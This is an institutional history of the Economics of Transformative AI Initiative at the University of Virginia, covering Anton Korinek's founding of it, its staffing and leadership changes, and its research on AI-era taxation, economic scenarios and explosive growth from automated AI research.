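# EconTAI at the University of Virginia: founding, mission and institutional history

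## How Anton Korinek came to found the initiative

The Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) is a small research initiative in the Department of Economics at the University of Virginia (UVA). The economist Anton Korinek launched it in August 2025. Its researchers study how AI systems that match or exceed human abilities would affect the economy, and which policies would help.

### The term and its threshold

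The term "transformative AI" is older than the initiative and came from outside academic economics. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a November 2024 white paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, takes it from Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It means AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in far less time. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to perform the full range of human cognitive work at human level or better. Transformative AI could therefore arrive without AGI. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus* (Sablik 2025), Korinek says that many powerful systems, none of them AGI, could together transform the economy.

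The 2024 white paper proposed seven groups of measurable indicators, ranging from computing power and energy use to share prices and labour's share of income, and warned that no single one would show a sharp boundary. It also reported that others had suggested output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the industrial-age average, as a marker.

A year later, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) set its own threshold for transformative AI, based on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and economists' usual measure of technical progress. According to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI counts as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. It might do so through new goods and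 production processes, new kinds of organisation, or an abundance of cognitive labour relative to everything else.

The threshold is a multiple of the starting growth rate, so what it implies depends on that rate. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Korinek said that technology has advanced by 2 to 3% a year since the Industrial Revolution. At 2%, productivity doubles in 35 years. At three times that rate, 6%, it doubles in about 12 years, and at five times, 10%, in a little over 7. Over 35 years, productivity would rise nearly eightfold at 6% and about 28-fold at 10%. With a more cautious starting rate of 1%, the doubling times are 70, 23 and 14 years. All of these rates are well below the 30% marker, at which output would double in under three years.

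### From financial crises to AI

Korinek came to the subject from another field. He had taught himself to program and studied neural networks as a teenager, though, while growing up in Austria, according to Sablik. He studied economics, mathematics and law in Vienna and worked in finance and IT in the late 1990s, according to *Anton Korinek*, a short biography from Brookings, the Washington think tank where he has held fellowships. He started his doctorate at Columbia in 2001. His adviser there was Joseph Stiglitz, who won the Nobel Prize that year. Korinek told Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight* that nobody had done more to form him as an economist.

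Korinek's early research on financial crises examined which policies prevent them and how emerging economies should regulate the money that flows across their borders. In his July 2025 curriculum vitae, Korinek (2025) lists assistant professorships at the University of Maryland from 2007 to 2013 and at Johns Hopkins from 2013 to 2018.

Korinek turned to AI in 2015, when progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was running ahead of what people had expected in the 1990s. His reasoning, as he described it to Sablik, was that if the brain is a very complicated neural network, and artificial networks can already do impressive things, then one has to ask whether they will eventually do everything else a brain does, and how soon. His first child was born that year, which made the question personal. He guessed at the time that very powerful AI was a couple of decades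 away.

When UVA was about to hire Korinek, he told his future colleagues, "I am shifting my research towards AI," and they supported him, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He joined in 2018 as an associate professor, with appointments in the Department of Economics and at Darden, the university's graduate business school, and became a full professor in 2021. At UVA he also found the Human and Machine Intelligence Group, an interdisciplinary circle of researchers who study AI. Korinek told Cole that the group helped him keep up with the technology and gave him company outside economics. Cole does not say when he joined it. A specialised centre for the economics of advanced AI came years later.

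By then he had begun to publish on AI, including a January 2018 paper with Stiglitz on what it would do to incomes and unemployment. The paper was issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US non-profit that publishes economists' working papers and runs their conferences. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an essay for the NBER's magazine, Korinek (2024) sets out the argument that came to organise this work. Each economic age has a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits how much the economy can produce and whose owners do well. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land. Technology barely advanced, population grew to whatever the land could feed, and labour was cheap. Then machines and factories replaced land as the main input alongside labour. Because people can always build more of them, labour became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies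 rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots can do what workers do, labour can be manufactured too, so growth speeds up and labour loses the scarcity that made it valuable.

In March 2024, Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled one future in which automation continues at its familiar pace and two in which AGI arrives after 5 or 20 years. Wages rise steadily in the first scenario. In the AGI scenarios, output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse. The model's results depend on the assumption that machines come to perform every task. Korinek uses them for scenario planning, which means preparing policies for several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

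Korinek's sense of urgency changed in September 2022, when he saw a demonstration of a modern chatbot for the first time and was, he told Sablik, "quite blown away". He concluded that general-purpose systems were coming much sooner than he had thought, and that he should choose carefully what to work on before machines could do better research than he could. He settled on the economics of advanced AI and the use of AI in economic research.

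### A community before a centre

For several years, the institutions that hosted this work were mostly outside UVA. In his July 2024 curriculum vitae, Korinek (2024) listed himself as head of economics research at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, a role he had held since 2021, and as a senior adviser to a Partnership on AI project on shared prosperity. He had also begun that year to lead a research network on AI at CEPR, a European network of economists.

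In March 2024, a workshop at Asilomar in California discussed the economics of transformative AI, the initiative's exact subject. That November's white paper grew partly out of those discussions. Korinek wrote it with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab funded the work, and Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell assisted with the research.

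The work was urgent because the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of a general AI system had moved from 2062, as it stood in 2020, to 2032 by the time the paper was written. The paper posed sixteen questions under eight headings: growth, innovation, income distribution, concentration of power, geopolitics, information, AI safety, and human meaning. Some were standard economic questions with AI as a new input. Others went beyond standard economics, such as how people would keep a sense of worth if humanity solved "the economic problem", as Keynes predicted it would. The paper also called for a public dashboard to show whether explosive growth was approaching, welfare measures that count free digital goods, and simulated economies populated by AI agents.

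In the paper's last pages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues complained that large sums were going into building AI while very little went to understanding its economic effects. As next steps, they named a fuller agenda, working groups, partnerships and institutional support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first issued the fuller agenda, which made the transition itself a ninth "Grand Challenge", through the NBER in September 2025, and it appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. EconTAI is one answer to the call for institutional support, although the white paper mentions no plan for a centre at UVA.

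Around January 2025 Korinek organised a conference in San Francisco. In an interview on the plane home, UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?*, he said that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and several senior people from OpenAI had taken part. He was therefore able to bring economists together with AI developers before he had a centre.

### Why economists had left the question alone

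Korinek's explanation is professional habit. For two centuries economists have argued against the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is gone for good. They usually reply that automation makes goods cheaper and people richer, so people spend more, and displaced workers move to tasks that machines cannot do. Korinek accepts this reply for past technologies, but it depends on there being such tasks. If AI can substitute for people at every kind of cognitive work, and robots follow, workers have nowhere to move, and a worker's wage falls towards the cost of the machine that could replace her. Korinek told UVA Today that economists who have spent careers correcting the fallacy may find it harder to notice when their usual reply no longer holds.

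Another reason was disbelief. Korinek told Sablik that until very recently almost nobody in the profession took the possibility seriously, and he credited the NBER with helping to make it a respectable topic. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe how the editors asked speakers at an NBER conference in September 2025 to suspend disbelief, assume the technology exists, and work out what follows for their own field.

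The white paper also cites better reasons for doubt than habit and disbelief. William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was replacing labour fast enough to set off a growth explosion, and largely failed to find them. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that automating only the tasks AI is most clearly on track to automate would do little for growth. Neither argument depends on confusion about the lump of labour. The disagreement is about how much human work AI will come to do, a question about technology that economists have no special tools to settle. Korinek argues for studying it anyway because the stakes are high and preparation is slow, reasoning that holds even for someone who thinks the probability of widespread automation is modest.

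AI became powerful about twice as fast as Korinek had guessed in 2015, but it has affected the economy more slowly than he expected. In the San Francisco Fed talk of April 2025, he predicted, while stressing how little confidence he had, that AI agents would noticeably affect productivity and the labour market within twelve months, and that the productivity gain would show up in macroeconomic statistics. In Cole's article of September 2026, he says of the big macroeconomic picture that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

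### The months before the launch

By early 2025, governments and companies were asking Korinek for advice. He sat on a small international expert panel that wrote a report on AI for the G7. He told UVA Today that he had drafted several of the report's sections and helped develop its central framework. The framework again used scenario planning, with a matrix for governments to check how ready they were for different speeds of AI progress, and ten recommendations for immediate action.

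Outside funding for Korinek's research also predates the initiative. *University of Virginia* (2025), a grant notice dated 1 February from the Future of Life Institute, lists a recommended $109,564 to support his work on the economics of transformative AI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from AI. The notice came out six months before EconTAI's launch and does not name it, so it is evidence of outside funding for Korinek's research but does not, on its own, show that the grant was a founding grant for the initiative.

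In late April 2025 Anthropic named Korinek to its new Economic Advisory Council. Hendrick reports in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that the council had ten members and that its work would feed into the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's effort to track how people use AI in their jobs. Korinek was to give guidance on research and comment on the company's assessments of its economic impact. He took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest for the time being, but he went to work for Anthropic in 2026.

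Korinek's curriculum vitae of July 2025 lists the council seat. It also lists him as faculty director of the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative from 2025, a position that was not on the previous summer's version.

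## Launch, place in the university and leadership

### The launch date

The university was already hiring for the initiative in July 2025, the month of that curriculum vitae. By 7 July a job site carried its advertisement, *Manager, Economics of Transformative AI Initiative*, for a part-time administrator at "a new research forum" led by Korinek. In a longer version later that month, the university wanted someone to help the faculty "create processes and procedures to establish the initiative", so EconTAI apparently had no working routine yet.

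Sablik gives August 2025 as EconTAI's launch date. The university announced the launch near the end of *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People*, a story about Korinek's inclusion in *TIME* magazine's 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The College and Graduate School of Arts & Sciences, which contains the economics department, wrote there that he "is launching" EconTAI. The story is undated, but Sablik places the *TIME* listing in August too. There seems to have been no separate founding announcement. August 2025 is best understood as the month the initiative became public, since work to set it up had begun by early July at the latest.

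### Department, college and business school

The University of Virginia's economics department lists EconTAI under "Centers & Labs" in its website menu, alongside the Environmental Inequality Lab, Veconlab and the Virginia Center for Economic Policy. Arts & Sciences said in its announcement that the launch had its "support", but did not specify whether that meant money, staff time or office space.

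People at the university have used different terms for EconTAI. It was a "research forum" in the advertisement and a "research center" in the announcement, and Korinek called it "a research group I recently founded" when talking to Columbia Economics. Korinek's description fits the evidence best, since the known founding team was three professors, with a vacancy for an administrator.

Darden appears to have no formal role in EconTAI and to be linked to it only through Korinek's joint appointment. The biography on his Darden faculty page includes his EconTAI title, and the page lists his office in Monroe Hall, where his economics colleague Lee Lockwood also works. Arts & Sciences mentioned Darden in the announcement only as an affiliation of Korinek's, and the university does not seem to have named the school as a sponsor or partner of EconTAI. Buie-Moltz's July 2026 article for Darden on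 Korinek's public work, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, does not mention the initiative.

Darden has its own AI centre, the LaCross Institute for Ethical AI in Business, with a separate managing director, Patrick Higgins, and a December conference. Buie-Moltz treats the conference purely as a LaCross event, even though EconTAI's Korinek gave the closing keynote in 2025.

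### Staff and money

The first advertisement offered $30,000 to $40,000 for the part-time post, which might become full-time. By 26 July the university had widened the vacancy, under the same job number, to *Manager or Associate Director for Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI)*. The new advertisement specified 20 hours a week for the manager, which makes the earlier salary range equivalent to $60,000 to $80,000 full-time. The manager would handle the faculty's correspondence, run events, maintain the website and track spending. A candidate with a master's degree could instead become a full-time associate director, who would also coordinate research assistants and visiting scholars, draft policy memos, look for grants and deal with policymakers and companies.

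In both versions, the job would continue only if there was funding. The wider job description shows that the organisers hoped for visitors, assistants and a strategic plan, but the post they were sure they wanted was half-time and administrative. The university does not appear to have announced whether it filled the job, with whom, or at which level.

EconTAI has not published a budget. Arts & Sciences is its only backer on record, and the amount of that support is unstated. The Future of Life Institute's earlier grant was for Korinek's own research. The associate director's duties included finding grant opportunities and helping to write proposals, which suggests that the organisers still wanted more outside money in the summer of 2025.

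### Halperin and Lockwood

Arts & Sciences named two other UVA economists in the announcement, Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Basil Halperin*, Halperin received his doctorate from MIT in 2024 and has also worked as a data scientist at Uber and a quantitative analyst at the investment firm AQR. After his doctorate, he held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Stanford lab. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, reports in its profile *Basil Halperin* that he joined UVA as an assistant professor in autumn 2025, within weeks of the launch. He works on monetary economics, growth and AI.

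Lockwood, a professor, was already well established in public finance, social insurance and the economics of ageing. He won a national award in 2019 for a paper on how people insure themselves against the risks of late life. His University of Virginia department page, *Lee Lockwood*, now lists transformative AI first among his interests. In its profile of him as an award winner, the retirement-finance company TIAA highlights AI safety within that work and says he studies how policy can steer AI development towards good outcomes. He and Korinek also published a primer on public finance in the age of AI in November 2025.

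### Was it the first?

In its announcement, Arts & Sciences called EconTAI "the first dedicated research center" focused on preparing the economy for AI that may soon match or exceed human intelligence. The University of Virginia repeated the claim on the college's fundraising site. UVA Today's version of the story, *UVA professor named to list of most influential people in AI*, makes the much narrower claim that EconTAI is the first such centre "at UVA". The press contact on that version is a writer in the college dean's office, so the two texts probably have a common origin. The university has not explained the difference.

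The broader claim is harder to support because of Stanford, where Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab funded the 2024 white paper nine months before EconTAI's launch. The lab has since built on that work. *Full-Time Postdoctoral Fellow* advertises a two-year research post there on transformative AI from autumn 2026, at $85,000 to $90,000 a year. Its topics, which include explosive growth, wages, concentrated power and AI safety, overlap heavily with EconTAI's. Applications closed in January 2026, so the white paper is much better evidence of what Stanford was doing before August 2025 than the advertisement, which is weak evidence.

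The word "dedicated" makes the claim easier to defend. Stanford's lab studies digital technologies in general, with transformative AI as one programme, whereas EconTAI studies only transformative AI. Read that way, the claim may well be true, but it is only about how universities organise their centres. EconTAI was not the first group to do this research, and two of its three founding members had ties to the Stanford lab: Halperin had come from there, and Korinek is one of its fellows. UVA Today's wording of the claim is the safer one to repeat.

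### Korinek's leave and the co-directorship

Seven months after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had hired Korinek. The company was setting up the Anthropic Institute, an internal body under co-founder Jack Clark that combines the teams that stress-test its models, study their effects on society and track their effects on the economy. Korinek, one of three founding hires named, was to join the economics team while on leave from UVA and lead research on how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. Anthropic's announcement is undated, but Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported it on 16 March. According to Buie-Moltz, his title by July was head of Transformative AI Economic Studies.

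His start date is less clear. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a July article in *The Washington Post* (Tiku, 2026), lists him among three professors whom Google and Anthropic had hired "since May". He may have started work in that period, but Anthropic had announced the hire two months before May. Neither Anthropic nor the university seems to have said when his leave ends.

Korinek's position at EconTAI changed around the same time. Sablik listed him as Faculty Director in late 2025. By June 2026 TIAA listed Lockwood as "Faculty Co-Director, EconTAI", and in September Cole gave Korinek the same title. Darden's page still had his old title in August, probably because nobody had updated it. The change seems to have come between late 2025 and June 2026, and the university does not appear to have announced or explained it.

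It is not publicly known who was running EconTAI day to day in spring 2026. Lockwood had taken on part of the director's job, perhaps because Korinek was leaving for Anthropic. But Lockwood's department page listed him as "On Leave" in May, so both directors may have been away from their normal duties for a time. Professors on leave can still direct a small research group, and many use leave for research.

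### The Anthropic scenarios paper

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a large paper on EconTAI's subject, as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Neither the title page nor the acknowledgements mention EconTAI. The economist Alex Tabarrok also credits the paper to "Anthropic's economic team" in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026).

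The paper's model projects output, wages and unemployment up to 2030 from assumptions about AI. Production consists of many tasks, and each instance of a task, such as reviewing one contract, is done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a task's share of total spending is proportional to the square root of its cost relative to the general price level. If AI cuts that relative cost to a quarter, the share halves, and more of the economy's spending goes to tasks that are still expensive. AI affects only cognitive jobs in the model. Some workers who lose these jobs stay unemployed for a while, because a software engineer, for example, cannot quickly become an electrician.

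Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and in the substantial one it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher and growing at 15% a year, half the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median expectations were close to the substantial scenario.

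In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is a third larger, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. Tabarrok takes this as support for his argument that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. Pay still shifts substantially between workers, with cognitive wages ending up 11.5% below their path without AI and other wages 34% above it.

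This is much milder than Korinek's 2024 work with Suh, in which AGI makes wages collapse. The difference probably comes largely from limits that Korinek and colleagues acknowledge in the newer model. It assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so physical work remains for people to do, and it stops at 2030. It also omits some of the feedback between AI research and further automation, so it cannot produce the research-driven growth explosion that Korinek and Halperin studied with two co-authors in a separate 2026 paper.

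### Independence

Korinek advised Anthropic without pay in 2025, but he is now on the company's staff while co-directing a university initiative that studies policy towards the AI industry.

The two roles could conflict over tax policy, for example. Korinek told Sablik in September 2025 that, if human consumption became a smaller part of the economy, governments might ultimately have to tax the capital behind AI systems. He was describing his public-finance paper, whose co-author now directs EconTAI with him. Such a tax could apply to Anthropic, his employer. Korinek took this position before he joined the company, and there is no sign that he has dropped it, but readers of EconTAI's future work on the subject will want to know that he works there.

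Tiku's article names Korinek and reports general concerns about such moves. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, expected the new recruits to push for more data and credited Anthropic for what it had already shared. But she said the public would lose if the recruits could not speak freely. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School argued that the mere prospect of a job at an AI company can narrow what academics study and recommend.

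Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, was blunter and compared the situation to writing about climate change at Exxon. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He would not name the companies, so nobody can check whether Anthropic is among them. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, published in *Lawfare*, Frazier (2026) worried that universities may lose the people society needs to govern what the companies build. None of these critics was writing about EconTAI specifically, though a three-professor group whose founder goes on leave is a fair example of Frazier's concern.

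For Anthropic's reply, Tiku quotes Clark, who said in May that the company's research helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings reflect badly on AI. The scenarios paper is some evidence for this, since a company that wanted only good news would be unlikely to publish a scenario with mass unemployment among office workers. But it doesn't address Carson's complaint, which is about papers that never appear. The paper also has a disclaimer that its views may not be Anthropic's. One of its authors, Peter McCrory, is the company's chief economist. In The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he describes his team as also trying to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. If that work succeeds, the economists will have some influence over the company, but they will also be closer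 to its business decisions than outside academics are.

The university has been open about Korinek's two roles, which Cole reports together. It does not seem to have published rules for managing them or said whether he stays out of EconTAI decisions that affect Anthropic. There is no sign that Anthropic funds EconTAI, but without a published list of funders, outsiders cannot rule it out.

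## Stated mission and activities

### What the initiative is for

In the July 2025 job advertisement, the University of Virginia gave EconTAI's mission as research on "the economic implications of advanced AI and policies to navigate the transition". When the university announced the launch, around August, it added public education and "policy translation", which presumably means turning findings into advice that officials can use. It also listed the subjects as labour markets, productivity, inequality and growth.

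Korinek told Cole in 2026 that EconTAI aims to study "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". Economists can study existing chatbots by comparing firms that use them with firms that don't, but nobody has data on systems that don't exist yet. EconTAI's economists therefore mostly build models and work out what follows from their assumptions.

None of these statements mentions technical alignment research, work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They cover governance in the form of economic policy and institutions: what to tax, how to support people who lose their work, and who should own the machines. Korinek did tell Sablik that "we need technical safety research and robust governance frameworks", and he cited a rough calculation by Chad Jones of Stanford that would justify spending more than 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI. But he also said that he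 would probably have little impact on some of the worst scenarios, and that he concentrates on those where economic analysis could help.

*Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), the slides for Korinek's June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, uses safety risks as an example of a harm that a tax could discourage. It also lists "AI alignment and oversight" among the jobs that might remain for people.

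According to Cole, Korinek's research centres on how to distribute the benefits of AGI broadly and how to improve the models economists use to understand it. He has written about distribution in a paper on taxation with Lockwood, and about the models in a paper on automated AI research with Halperin and two others.

### Taxing an economy without much labour

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could raise money if machines could do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work. Their definition of transformative AI therefore requires advanced robots and is more demanding than the usual one.

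In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 67, close to the two-thirds share that Korinek gave Sablik, and a 30% tax on wages raises about 20. If AI doubles output to 200 while total wages fall to 40, the same tax raises 12, which is 6% of output instead of 20%. To collect 20% of output again, the government would need 40, which is everything that workers earn.

Revenue from a consumption tax holds up better. If people consume three-quarters of output in both economies, a 27% sales tax raises about 20 in the original economy and about 40 in the richer one. Revenue grows with output because the owners of the machines also buy things.

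Korinek and Lockwood make the argument formally with a standard production function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). Output Y depends on productivity A, capital K and labour L, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Workers receive the rest, 1−α, so a wage tax at rate τ raises a share τ(1−α) of output. Even a 100% rate could not raise more than 1−α, and long before the rate got that high, people would work less. As α approaches one, the largest share of output that a wage tax can raise approaches zero.

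Korinek and Lockwood argue for taxing consumption before profits because of how the taxes affect saving. People pay for their lifetime consumption out of their wages and initial wealth, so a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a tax on initial wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, because money spent later is taxed at the same rate as money spent now. Taxing the normal return to capital, the return investors require before they will invest at all, does discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood give that tax only a supporting role at this stage, for cases where consumption taxes are hard to collect or easy to evade. Profits above the normal return, such as those from land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset, are a better target because taxing them doesn't discourage investment.

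Tax economists disagree about whether to exempt the normal return on capital from tax. Korinek and Lockwood note that in 2011 Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommended taxing capital income without this exemption.

Consumption taxes can fail as well. Suppose output reaches 1,000 but people consume only 100, while autonomous AI systems put most of the rest into chips, power plants and robots. The 27% sales tax then raises 27, less than 3% of output. At this point Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly.

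They treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest, because whatever people take now cannot grow. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%. With a capital stock of 2,000, a 4% tax would raise 80 a year. A stock that would grow by 10% without the tax would still grow by about 6% with it. More patient people would choose a lower rate and let the stock grow faster.

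Two taxes that have already been proposed would suit different stages. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, could work in the first stage if only final consumers paid it, since it would then be a consumption tax. A tax on computing power would discourage investment in the first stage and makes more sense in the second. For the period before either stage, Korinek and Lockwood suggest public investment funds that hold shares in AI, commitments by companies to share exceptional profits, and wider ownership of AI companies.

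This all depends on how far labour's share falls. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that demand for some human-made goods and services may persist, and say they focus on severe displacement because it would require the most rethinking. Even in the extreme scenario in Korinek's later Anthropic paper, labour's share falls only from 60% to 45% by 2030. A wage tax at an unchanged rate would then still raise three-quarters as much revenue relative to output. The near-term case is therefore mostly for preparing, for example by improving how consumption taxes are administered. Taxing AI capital later would also require governments to be able to collect from autonomous systems, which is as much a problem of control as of public finance.

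In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) of Harvard Business School took the prospect seriously and compared the possible change in tax policy with the creation of the welfare state and the introduction of the modern income tax.

### Automating AI research

Korinek told Cole that the "headline result" of his latest paper was a possible growth explosion "within as little as three years" if AI research were fully automated. Cole doesn't give the paper's title, but the subject matches *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, Halperin, Thomas Houlden of Columbia and Korinek.

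The figure in their abstract is six years, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Cole does not explain the difference. Korinek may have had a faster case in mind, but the six-year figure is better to cite because the abstract states its assumptions.

Suppose a single feedback loop makes an AI system improve at a percentage rate proportional to its ability, starting at 10% a year. Its ability doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into ten years, and economists call the date when the ten years end a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in practice growth would keep accelerating until something left out of the model slowed it down. If instead each improvement is enough harder to find than the last, each doubling takes longer than the one before and growth fades.

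Historically, ideas have become harder to find. The page for the March 2026 podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026) gives the example of computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace has required about 8% more researchers each year. The supply of human researchers cannot grow at that rate forever, but the supply of AI researchers could, as long as somebody pays for the chips they run on.

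Davidson and colleagues therefore model several loops at once. Better software makes AI workers more capable, and they help improve software, chips and technology in general. Better chips make it cheaper to run more AI workers. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that the condition for an explosion is that a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

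Whether the economy meets this condition depends on labour's current share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. If automation is equal across all sectors, the threshold is only 13% of tasks. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. An economy just over the threshold could still take many decades to reach the singularity.

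The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that abundant output from automated tasks can make up for scarce output from human ones. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 20% of the economy and increases their output a thousandfold. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption that Davidson and colleagues use, total output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about four, and further increases would keep raising it. If the tasks complement one another more strongly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output rises by only 25%, and no amount of extra AI work can push it higher because the unautomated tasks limit it.

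This is the strongest objection to the result. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links". In their accounts of past US growth, machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, and the tasks that stay with people limit the gain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will not accelerate until machines do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also warns that the dangers of AI could arrive before the benefits, since someone could use an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system while other bottlenecks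 still hold back growth.

Davidson and colleagues accept in their column that bottlenecks are important, but they reply that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag, and they show that explosive growth is still possible in that case. However, both the 13% threshold and the six-year simulation leave out the bottlenecks, so the reply supports the possibility of an explosion but not the date. The remaining dispute is over how quickly AI will take over the tasks that people still do, and the historical record is a weak guide to that if future AI is very different from past machines. Korinek has used both approaches, since the Anthropic scenarios paper assumes an elasticity of 0.5.

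Other estimates of AI's effect are far lower. According to Phillips and Korinek, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Korinek considers this reasonable for the AI of 2024, but says it omits later progress and the way AI feeds back into its own development.

### Scenario-planning workshops

EconTAI's clearest public activity apart from research is scenario planning. It co-wrote the scenarios for the *Transformative AI Scenario Planning Workshop*, which Societal AI at UVA organised and scheduled for 28 March 2026 at the university's School of Data Science. Korinek was the only named speaker.

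The organisers planned for students and faculty to spend three and a half hours on a hypothetical future in which AGI was beginning to transform society. Participants would split into groups on education, economic policy, industry, and society and culture, and draft policies for that future. The organisers published these details in advance, so they don't show how many people came or what they proposed.

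In September, Cole described a larger role for EconTAI, reporting that it "organizes scenario planning workshops across UVA" for faculty and students in every field. Korinek said he hoped participants would use their expertise to think about how rapid advances in AI would affect their subjects. He had given economists similar advice a year earlier in his interview with Sablik, saying that labour economists should study how transformative AI would affect labour and specialists in industrial organisation should study how it would affect market structure. The workshops extend that approach to people who know about schools or culture, areas in which the three economists have no special expertise.

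### EconTAI's work and its members' own

EconTAI's own research is harder to identify. In their September 2025 NBER workshop slides for *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) list their affiliations as the University of Virginia, EconTAI and the NBER. The Brookings version of the paper, dated 30 December, omits EconTAI. They wrote it for a Brookings research centre, where Korinek did part of the work as a visiting fellow.

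The abstract of the paper on AI research does not mention EconTAI either. In the column, Davidson and colleagues say that the research dates from Korinek's time at the University of Virginia, again without naming the initiative. They also describe Halperin as a doctoral student at MIT, although he had already joined the Virginia faculty, so the column is unreliable on affiliations. Both papers are on EconTAI's subject and by its founding members, so it is reasonable to count them as part of its research, provided that Brookings, the NBER and the outside co-authors also get credit.

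Korinek organised the NBER conference of September 2025 with Agrawal and Brynjolfsson, and the NBER hosted it. The resulting book, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as ranging from innovation and employment to human purpose and existential risk. Korinek and Lockwood, both members of EconTAI, wrote chapter 15, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), but the conference and the book were the work of a much wider group of economists.

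Korinek likewise spoke as an individual at another centre's event when he gave the closing keynote at the LaCross Institute's conference in December 2025. For the Bank of England keynote, he listed EconTAI alongside the university and the Anthropic Institute, and said the views were his own. That talk drew on work with several other co-authors, including a paper with Patrick McKelvey on measuring the "AI economy" separately from the human one and notes with Mikael Juselius on monetary policy.

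The most prominent example is "We Must Act Now", a public statement that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published on 13 July 2026. According to Buie-Moltz, Korinek organised it with Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. More than 200 economists and technology leaders signed it, including over a dozen Nobel laureates. They called for urgent study of how transformative AI would affect the economy, and for institutions that could steer it. Buie-Moltz reports that they wanted more research and preparation on employment, productivity, education and public institutions, which is close to EconTAI's mission. Halperin also signed, but EconTAI was not an organiser, and Korinek was by then on leave at Anthropic.

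### From research to outreach

EconTAI's name appeared on research within about a month of the launch, in the September 2025 slides. Policy writing followed on 8 January 2026 with *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026), a short version of the tax paper. It is a good example of the "policy translation" that the university had promised, although Brookings published it. The paper on automated AI research also began to circulate that month, and the NBER issued it in May.

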